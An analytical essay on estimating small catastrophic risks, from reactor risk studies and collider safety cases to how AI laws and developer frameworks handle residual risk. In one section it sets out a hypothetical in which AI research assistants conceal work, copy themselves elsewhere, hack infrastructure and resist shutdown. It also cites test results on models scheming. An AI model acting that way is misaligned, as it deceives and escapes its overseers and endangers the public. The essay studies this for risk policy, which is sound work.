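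Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose that a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years, and that its core melts only if two emergency pumps then both fail. The analysts draw an event tree, which starts from the loss of cooling and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. For each safeguard they draw a fault tree, which lists everything that could stop it. A pump may fail because its motor is faulty, a valve sticks or a mechanic left the valve closed. Records from similar equipment show how often each fault occurs. Say that these faults together stop a pump once in 1,000 attempts to start it.

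If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in a million attempts (0.001 × 0.001). Normal cooling fails once in ten years, so the core melts about once in ten million years. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops the other pump too, such as a bad batch of bearings or a flood in the room they share. Then both pumps fail about once in 10,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.001), and the core melts about once in 100,000 years. The accident is a hundred times more likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would probably stop it too.

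The estimate therefore depends heavily on the tenth of failures that the pumps share, which is hard to observe. If the crew tests both pumps every month, they should fail together about once in 830 years. Analysts can pool the records of a hundred plants and expect one such case about every eight years, but they then have to decide whether a flooded pump room in one plant is relevant to a pump room on a hill. GRS faced the same difficulty with the two shutdown systems at Kalkar.

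A real study adds up thousands of such sequences. Rasmussen's team admitted that it had "no way of proving" that it had included every sequence that mattered, but thought its systematic search made an important omission unlikely. According to a later NRC history, the executive summary presented the low probabilities with great assurance even though the data were limited and the results uncertain. After fierce criticism, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. In January 1979, two months before the core of Three Mile Island's second reactor melted, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

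German engineers applied the method to the Biblis B plant on the Rhine. In 1979 they estimated about one core melt in 10,000 years. In a second study, published in 1989, they estimated that the safety systems would fail to cope about 30 times in a million years. When they also counted on the crew to improvise with other equipment, the estimate fell to about four core melts in a million years. The plant was much the same in both 1989 calculations, so most of this eightfold improvement depends on a judgement about how well people will work in a damaged power station.

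### Three accidents or five melted cores?

Power reactors around the world have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, so there is at last something to compare these figures with. The rate depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years (rounded) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide, to March 2011 | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Melted reactors worldwide, to March 2011 | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
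| Accidents worldwide, to 2026 | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted reactors worldwide, to 2026 | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents in the United States, to 2026 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and three reactors melted at Fukushima. The table leaves out partial melts at several early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Including them would raise the rate. Stopping the count just after an accident also raises it. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, which is within the table's range.

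Counting accidents more broadly requires deciding what an accident is. There is no authoritative public list, so Rose and Sweeting used data compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and an energy researcher. The probability also depends on the definition. For a random sample of five years, *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives a 14 per cent chance of an accident somewhere in the world at level 7, the top of the international scale, and a 67 per cent chance of one at level 4 or above.

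Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 fits the record fairly well. At that rate, the expected number of core-melt accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is one, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. His team studied only American plants, and for those the chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is about 22 per cent, so the single accident at Three Mile Island does not count against the estimate. A rate of one in 100,000 fits much less well, since it gives only about one chance in 870 of three or more accidents by now. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, similarly concluded that the record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions and over time.

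Defenders of the low figures reply that the sample includes unrepresentative reactors. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with control rods that could speed up the reaction, and TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi too low on a coast prone to tsunamis. Nobody would build either plant that way today. Rasmussen's team had warned against this kind of extrapolation in 1975, when it declined to multiply its figure by the thousand reactors then expected for the year 2000. Cars and aircraft had become safer with experience, and the team expected the same of reactors.

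This is partly right, since a figure for a new reactor in Finland is not a forecast for Ukraine in 1986. But every accident has particular causes, and engineers usually remove them afterwards. If that were enough reason to exclude an accident from the record, few accidents would count. Correcting the control rods removes only the risk that came from them. How much of the total risk that was depends on how many other faults remain, which nobody knows.

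A better test would be whether the accident rate has fallen. Rose and Sweeting found little or no effect of learning, depending on the data they used, whereas Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* notes that the rate fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl. Three accidents are too few to show a trend in core melts. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, therefore used precursors, events that could have led to a core melt if more had gone wrong, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. Precursors are much more common than meltdowns, but the analyst still has to estimate how close each one came to a meltdown. Wheatley and colleagues consider risk assessment weakest where it states the overall risk as an absolute number, and recommend supplementing it with precursor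 statistics.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Experience can begin to test a calculated probability of one in 20,000, but when the probability is one in a billion there is usually no experience to draw on, and the reader has only the argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far such a figure can be trusted if the argument might contain a mistake.

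Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Its readers want to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so their probabilities add up:

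P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. Then P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over 10⁻⁶. The risk is a thousand times larger than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the total by only about a tenth of a per cent, so the analysts would do better to have somebody look for errors.

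To judge whether one flawed argument in a thousand is a reasonable guess, Ord and colleagues look at how often scientific papers are retracted. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database have been, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospitals, where roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. These are loose comparisons, since a team of physicists checking a safety report has more time than a nurse giving out drugs. But the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if only one report in a million were flawed, the second part of the formula would equal 10⁻⁹ and double the published risk.

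The more doubtful number is P(X|not A), because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A bridge usually stands even if the engineer made a slip in calculating its strength. Ord and colleagues' own example, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York, shows this. Some physicists had feared that the machine might create "strange matter", which would convert the Earth into more of itself. The safety case rested partly on an analysis that put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year. That analysis needed about thirty steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in it.

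In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument physicists had relied on to show it was safe. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody is left to observe a planet that has been destroyed. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, before the disasters had had time to happen, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the flawed argument had given.

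Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. It could, but a risk put at one in a billion can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by far more. Another is that, by their reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong and one should accept the published figure, the risk in the example is still about one in ten million.

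The pencil example deserves a little more concern than they give it. Someone who assigned a probability of one in a million to each of a million unrelated stories about the end of the world would expect one of them to come true. So P(X|not A) has to be far below one in a thousand for most such stories. A higher value is justified only if there is some reason to take the danger seriously besides the failure of a reassuring argument, and the formula does not supply that reason. The German Constitutional Court similarly demanded a comprehensible account of how the harm would come about in the collider case.

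### What cosmic rays add to the collider's safety case

Ord and colleagues wrote while CERN was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). With 6.5 billion people alive, a one in a million risk of destroying the Earth corresponds to 6,500 expected deaths, even without counting later generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and one safety report in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for confidence that it was that low without further argument, and did not want the existing safety report to be the last word.

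That report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relies mainly on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than the collider can produce. About 250,000 of these reach the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions, against about 10¹⁷ planned in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The equivalent of the whole LHC programme has therefore already occurred about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area. For all the stars in the visible universe, the estimate is 10³¹ times.

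Judging the danger of artificial collisions from the record of natural ones is very different from calculating a small probability. It assumes only that the two kinds of collision are alike in the respects that matter, and it needs no theory of what the collisions might create. Reactor engineers in 1975, by comparison, had 200 reactor-years of operating experience.

The assumption is not quite true, however, because a cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies on at enormous speed and may pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and the product may be slow enough to stay in the Earth. This difference matters for the black holes that worried the complainant in Zurich. The LHC cannot make any under ordinary gravitational theory, but it might if space has extra dimensions. Ellis and colleagues expected such a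 black hole to evaporate at once through the radiation Stephen Hawking predicted. No experiment had detected that radiation, so they also considered what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

Most of the black holes would be electrically charged, and the Earth and the Sun would stop charged ones whatever their speed. Cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside both, with no visible effect. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to be stable, neutral and able to grow. With seven or more dimensions, it would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. With five or six, it could grow faster, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, so black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars. Astronomers can see that the stars have survived, and would still exist to observe the loss if the stars had been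 destroyed.

These arguments back one another up as spare pumps do, but a single mistake might defeat them all, because they rely on some shared physics and the same small group of people put them together. The shared physics helps in one case, because a black hole would lose its charge by a process that rests on nearly the same principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles failed and black holes were stable, the black holes would probably also stay charged, and the Earth would have stopped them long ago.

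Critics have complained less about the evidence than about how CERN presented it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the most detailed paper, by Giddings and Mangano, ultimately relied on eight particular white dwarfs, and that the official report, which Mangano helped write, drew a considerably stronger conclusion from it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The old white dwarfs are much better evidence than a number like that, which adds nothing to the case. The chance that a careful physicist has made a sign error somewhere is larger by more than thirty powers of ten.

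### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as an example of serious physicists getting a dangerous experiment wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would be nearly inert, but it contributed much of the yield. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

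Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, dispute half of the usual account, which is that the designers trusted an incomplete model and that the omission caused the disaster. Both worked for institutions with an interest in the story, Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, but they cite documents from the time. On 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test, the designers sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit for the yield, which was high enough to cover 15 megatons. They did not expect the bomb to reach this limit but wanted safety planners to allow for it. The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already ordered the aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this order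 may have saved lives.

The islanders had no such margin. The forecasters had underestimated how much fallout would come down from the stratospheric top of the mushroom cloud, and that fallout would have contaminated the atolls even at the predicted yield. Another bomb in the series yielded only 7 megatons, but its cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread almost as widely as Bravo's. About 665 islanders received too much radiation.

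So Bravo supports the formula, but not for the reason usually given. The designers knew their yield estimate was uncertain and allowed for error in it. The harm to the islanders came mainly from mistakes in the fallout model. Nobody had made a comparable allowance for that model, and a margin on one estimate, however generous, does not protect against a mistake in another.

### Can anyone verify one in 2.4 million?

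Reactor designers now give much smaller numbers than Rasmussen did. Westinghouse gives a core-melt frequency of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or one in 2.4 million years, for its AP1000, a reactor whose emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural air flow. Confirming this by experience with 95 per cent confidence would take about seven million reactor-years without a melt, which four hundred AP1000s would need almost 18,000 years to accumulate.

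*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) argues that nobody can know such a figure. Engineers normally learn how reliable a machine is by watching many copies fail, but they have to infer a reactor's reliability from tests on its parts and models of how the parts interact. The smaller the claimed probability, the closer to perfect those tests and models have to be, because a tiny error about corrosion, earthquakes or operators' habits can outweigh everything in the calculation. A new design such as the AP1000 may be safer, but engineers have less experience with it. Its rooftop water tank lasts about 72 hours, after which the crew needs power or has to refill it.

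Regulators use similar calculations to approve airliners, which are extremely reliable. Downer accepts that the calculations for airliners have turned out to be accurate, but denies that this is a reason to trust the ones for reactors. Thousands of similar aircraft make millions of flights, so manufacturers find their mistakes and correct them. The nuclear industry has a few hundred reactors of many designs, and the consequences of an accident are too serious for it to learn the same way.

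Downer and Ramana go further and argue that we should expect reactors to be unreliable for the same reason that we cannot know how reliable they are. Whatever engineers fail to understand when they predict how a reactor will behave, they also failed to understand when they designed it. This seems too strong, because a builder who does not know the strength of stone can make an arch three times as thick as seems necessary. Nobody will know exactly how safe the bridge is, but it may be very safe. The argument shows that the figure of one in 2.4 million is unproven, but not whether the true figure is one in a million or one in 10,000.

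Risk analysts often say that their critics take the numbers more seriously than they do. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, insists that decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based," meaning that regulators keep their traditional safety rules and use the calculation to find weak points. He adds that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the probabilities get lower. Similarly, Birkhofer wrote in GRS's *Stand der Risikountersuchungen bei Kernkraftwerken* (1983) that risk studies cannot prove safety in a strict mathematical sense and are most useful for checking whether a plant's protection is well balanced.

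Apostolakis gives examples of risk analysis finding dangers that experts had missed. Before 1975, nuclear experts thought severe core damage was much rarer than Rasmussen's team found it to be, and they had missed an important path by which radioactivity could bypass the containment. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Utah, analysts discovered that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock, so the builders added a vent. For one set of power units on the space shuttle, 20 scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the calculated risk of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of them had been missing from the engineers' list of 106 critical items.

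The shuttle also shows that some calculations are much better than others. Some old studies had put the chance of losing one as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, while an early risk assessment gave a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. By 2003 two shuttles had been lost in 113 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights is about 44 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 76, but less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. Apostolakis asked critics to give the space agency time to improve its methods. He wrote that the nuclear industry had had plenty of time and that one would expect its results to agree with operating experience, but on Raju's analysis they do not.

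Apostolakis acknowledges that the method handles some things badly or leaves them out, including mistakes that make an accident worse, software failures, design errors and an operator's attitude to safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that the plants' assessments also ignored the spent fuel in their storage pools. After Fukushima, Epstein wrote in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2011) that omissions in many risk assessments had encouraged complacency and weakened emergency planning. Epstein, a professional risk assessor, added that an absence of accidents is no measure of safety, because it depends largely on luck.

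Each omission could make the safety argument unsound, so the formula applies to reactors too. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the AP1000 analysis has missed something important, and that if it has, the reactor is only as safe as reactors have been so far, with one core melt in 4,000 years. Its core-melt frequency is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, seven times Westinghouse's figure. If the chance is 10 per cent, the frequency is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, sixty times Westinghouse's figure. These would still be good reactors by historical standards, but planning for one core melt in 40,000 years is different from planning for Westinghouse's one in 2.4 million.

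How much this matters depends on how people use the number. The analysts at the Utah incinerator could have been wrong about the probability of a fire by a factor of a hundred, and the vent would still have been a good idea. But Downer and Ramana object that governments also use such figures to leave the worst accidents out of evacuation plans, economic comparisons and decisions about where to build. Apostolakis's defence does not cover that use, because an official who leaves a town out of the evacuation plan on the grounds that a meltdown is too improbable needs the number to be roughly right.

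## Where do AI laws and developers draw the line?

Reactor analysts could give a frequency for a core melt, however uncertain. Nobody has such a figure for the worst AI accidents, so lawmakers and companies draw the line with words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "acceptable". One scenario helps show what these words include and leave out.

Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of its newest AI model as research assistants, and the copies have acquired an aim that nobody intended. They hide part of their work, copy themselves to rented computers elsewhere, and break into banks and power companies. When the staff notice, they cannot shut the copies down, and several thousand people die in the blackouts that follow. This would be a large-scale loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people find it difficult or impossible to regain that control. It could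 also happen slowly. Over ten years, firms and ministries might hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back, without any single event that killed anyone.

### The AI Act and the risks a provider can reduce

The European Union's AI Act sets out detailed planning duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run a power grid. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, then reduce the risks until the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

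The Commission's stricter 2021 draft covered all foreseeable risks and required providers to reduce them as far as possible. Lawyers disagree about whether the softer final wording lets a provider weigh safety against cost. If it does, a provider may stop testing for hazards once another month would cost more than its expected benefit, even though that month might reveal a potential disaster.

Paragraph 3 narrows Article 9 further, to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model could argue that it has no means of keeping that model under control, so the danger falls outside Article 9, however large it is. This makes some sense, since the model's maker is better placed to act and has separate duties under the Act. It is odd, though, that a provider must judge whether a reducible danger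 is acceptable but need not do so when nobody can reduce the danger by design. In the Kalkar case, the court also called the remaining uncertainty inescapable, but the authority first had to find that harm was practically excluded.

These duties do not yet apply, because an amending regulation postponed them in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties apply. Those standards may largely settle what "acceptable" means in practice, much as expert committees did for German reactors.

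### Four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with their duties under the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. Their statement appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

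CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its summary that signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets no minimum probability, so a signatory cannot omit loss of control by calling it remote. The slow version of the scenario fits this definition less well, because each model might still obey whoever runs it while society could no longer do without the models.

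For each risk, the company writes scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The company also defines tiers of model capability, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

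The scenarios need only be "appropriate" in number and detail. A company therefore has to consider loss of control, but not necessarily the way it eventually happens. An engineer in 1975 could likewise have studied core melts thoroughly and still missed the stuck valve and misread gauge of Three Mile Island.

Other provisions make such an omission less likely. Signatories must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and take account of near misses. They must also add a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their own assessment and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. This margin is roughly equivalent to the term that Ord and colleagues added for the chance that a safety argument is wrong. The code's introductory recitals accept the precautionary principle where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which resembles the "potential for concern" in the Wyhl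 decision. But recitals only guide interpretation and impose no separate duty.

Under the code, a danger beyond the four listed risks counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the European market and can spread at scale. A serious danger that older models pose just as much is therefore excluded. A company may also skip outside testing if its new model scores no higher than one it has already assessed and it foresees no materially different scenario. This exemption works well unless the company has overlooked something, in which case outside testers would be most useful.

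### More than fifty people in a single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the amount of harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, gives the definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

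- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The sudden version of the scenario fits this definition if the risk was foreseeable and material, but the slow version does not, because it contains no incident. Even a series of clear failures might not fit. Thirty separate incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 1,200 deaths but no catastrophe under the statute, while a single incident that killed 51 would count. The statute defines neither "incident" nor "material", so much depends on what a court would treat as one incident.

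SB 53 also entirely excludes risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The federal exclusion could matter for loss of control, since the model that escapes might be one used by an army or intelligence service.

For dangers inside the definition, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and handles incidents. The framework must also cover the use of models inside the company, which is where the scenario begins. The law requires the company to follow its own framework but does not set how safe a model has to be, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

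New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, an earlier version used the term "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That version also forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article and adopted California's definition in place of "critical harm". The law therefore covers somewhat smaller disasters than the earlier version did, but it no longer forbids developers to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of one.

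### Which risks do the developers track?

The American laws largely let companies decide where to draw the line in their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several of these frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the EU code. Companies revise their frameworks often, so later versions may differ from those of 2025.

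OpenAI had the most explicit test. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked a danger closely only if it met five criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can describe how the AI would cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
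4. Net new: people could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

The three categories that passed were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put others into "research categories", including models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly in tests. It committed to studying these and developing better measurements, but set no threshold at which it had to add safeguards. Most steps in the loss-of-control scenario therefore fell into the research categories, although the self-improvement category covered one important route to it. OpenAI dealt with political persuasion through its usage rules instead.

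Measurability is the most questionable of the five criteria. It has a practical justification, since a threshold can't trigger any action if nobody can measure whether it has been crossed. But whether a test exists depends on the state of research, not on how dangerous the model is. A danger might be plausible, deadly and irreversible and still be left off the list because nobody knows how to test for it. The judges in the Wyhl case, by contrast, held that such ignorance required the authority to consider precautions.

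Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. It kept cyberattacks under review without a threshold, and left out persuasion because Anthropic thought it was too poorly understood. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The research assistants in the scenario would probably have triggered this requirement.

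Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 started from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identified the capabilities a model would need for each. It covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. It also covered models that might undermine human control, but called its approach to these exploratory.

At all three companies, insiders decided whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's managers could approve or reject the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee supervised them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided and informed the board. Google DeepMind left the decision to internal governance bodies.

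The three frameworks also relied mainly on what a model can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring capabilities is only the start of an assessment. The analyst still has to trace how a capability would lead to harm and estimate how often and how badly. A company that only tests capabilities may know that its model can break into computers, but not how likely a blackout is.

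### Who owns what a safety case leaves over?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the established method with its AI version.

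In the established method, engineers first identify the hazards. They remove those they can, reduce the rest and record what they did. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Naming the owner lets an outsider find out who made the judgment, which is an advantage over the AI Act's phrase "judged to be acceptable".

Feakins and colleagues give an example of a risk that a developer might accept. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used a new training method to cut the rate of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in tests. Whether 1 per cent is small depends on how often models encounter situations like those in the tests. If the copies of a model encountered 10,000 such situations a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean 100 covert acts a day. Ordinary use should produce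 fewer, because the researchers designed the tests to provoke scheming, but nobody can work out the real number from the test result.

A safety case can also leave out a danger when somebody first lists the hazards. One influential proposal for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal would then count as a hazard from the start or only once the foreseeable damage reaches the billions, and who decides. They also criticise developers for concentrating on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

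For the gravest dangers they recommend a British principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The risk owner may stop reducing the risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They admit that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and think that the principle eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because no finite effort is disproportionate to a reduction in an infinite loss, so the risk owner could never stop. Somebody would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on its probability, since the principle includes neither.

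Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases are not designed to search comprehensively for scenarios or estimate probabilities. They want developers to do both separately and use the results as evidence in the safety case. This seems right, because people arguing that a model is safe will naturally concentrate on the dangers they have answers for.

### When is misalignment acceptable?

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does or pursues and what people value. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can remove it completely. People disagree about values and change them over time, and engineers cannot build every value and exception into a machine. The proposal concerns robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, though it also covers systems that act only in a digital environment.

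Van Lier and colleagues compare such a robot to a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the climbing frame low and the ground soft. In the same way, they call the residual risk of misalignment acceptable if it meets these conditions:

- It is limited. There are credible limits to the harm, taking into account how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse it and whether small harms might add up. A low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.
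- It is justified. The decision to tolerate it can stand up in public, including the questions of who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress.
- It is modifiable. People can reconsider the judgement when circumstances change.

The second condition improves on the phrase "socially adequate" because it requires reasons, which the phrase merely assumes. It also distinguishes a risk that people put up with from one that is ethically acceptable. People may put up with a risk because nobody told them about it or offered an alternative, which is why the Hiroshima judges' inference from public silence about volcanoes was weak.

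The first condition is harder to apply. Read literally, it would forbid any system that could cause a catastrophe, however improbable, which amounts to the absolute safety that the Kalkar ruling refused to demand. Van Lier and colleagues probably mean that a low probability alone doesn't justify accepting the danger. But then they need to explain what probability is too high once the other considerations are taken into account, and they give no figure or method for that.

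One proposal is to introduce robots step by step, as a social experiment that people can correct or stop. Designers first make the system's behaviour reasonably predictable and match it to a suitable setting, then test in public places what it has learned before anyone uses it at home. This is sensible when the likely harm is minor, such as a robot dropping plates. It gives much less protection against a sudden loss of control, because people can no longer stop the experiment. For such cases, the useful part of the proposal is its instruction not to deploy a system whose residual risk nobody can credibly limit.

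### The scenario under each text

| Text | Sudden loss of control | Slow loss of control | Who accepts the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Covered only if the provider of a high-risk system can reasonably reduce it | Probably outside | The provider |
| EU code of practice | Every signatory must assess it | Unclear if each model still obeys | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
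| California, SB 53 | Covered if foreseeable and material | Outside: no single incident | The company, which publishes its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Outside | As in California |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement tracked; most other routes only studied | Probably outside: hard to measure | Management, under a board committee |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Covered once a model can do a junior researcher's work | Outside | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
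| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covered by an exploratory approach | Outside | Internal governance bodies |
| *Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026 | No deployment without credible limits on the harm | Covered: small harms can add up | Open, but the decision needs a public justification |

Most of the binding and company texts leave out the slow version for reasons unrelated to its probability. It involves no single incident, has no obvious test and is not caused by any one company. Lawmakers may have had good grounds for choosing dangers that an inspector can recognise.

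### Would these rules satisfy the Kalkar court?

At Kalkar, parliament and the licensing authority decided which risks people had to bear. The AI rules leave that judgement to the company that wants to go ahead. Under the EU code, the company must set and justify its criteria for acceptable risk and send its reasoning to the AI Office, but it needs no licence. If people have to bear a residual risk because a legitimate authority accepted it for them, AI developers have a weak case for imposing such risks. Legislators have allowed companies to assess these dangers, but that does not mean they have accepted the dangers on the public's behalf.

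The companies' defenders can reply that nobody else understands the models well enough, and that German officials also depended on industry experts. The experts who led the drafting of the code evidently saw the problem, since they called for a Commission safety unit of 100 staff. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers calculate the risk, independent experts check it, and regulators compare it with a limit society has set in advance. This would depend on very small probabilities, with all their weaknesses, but it would at least separate the people who estimate the danger from those who decide how much of it is tolerable.

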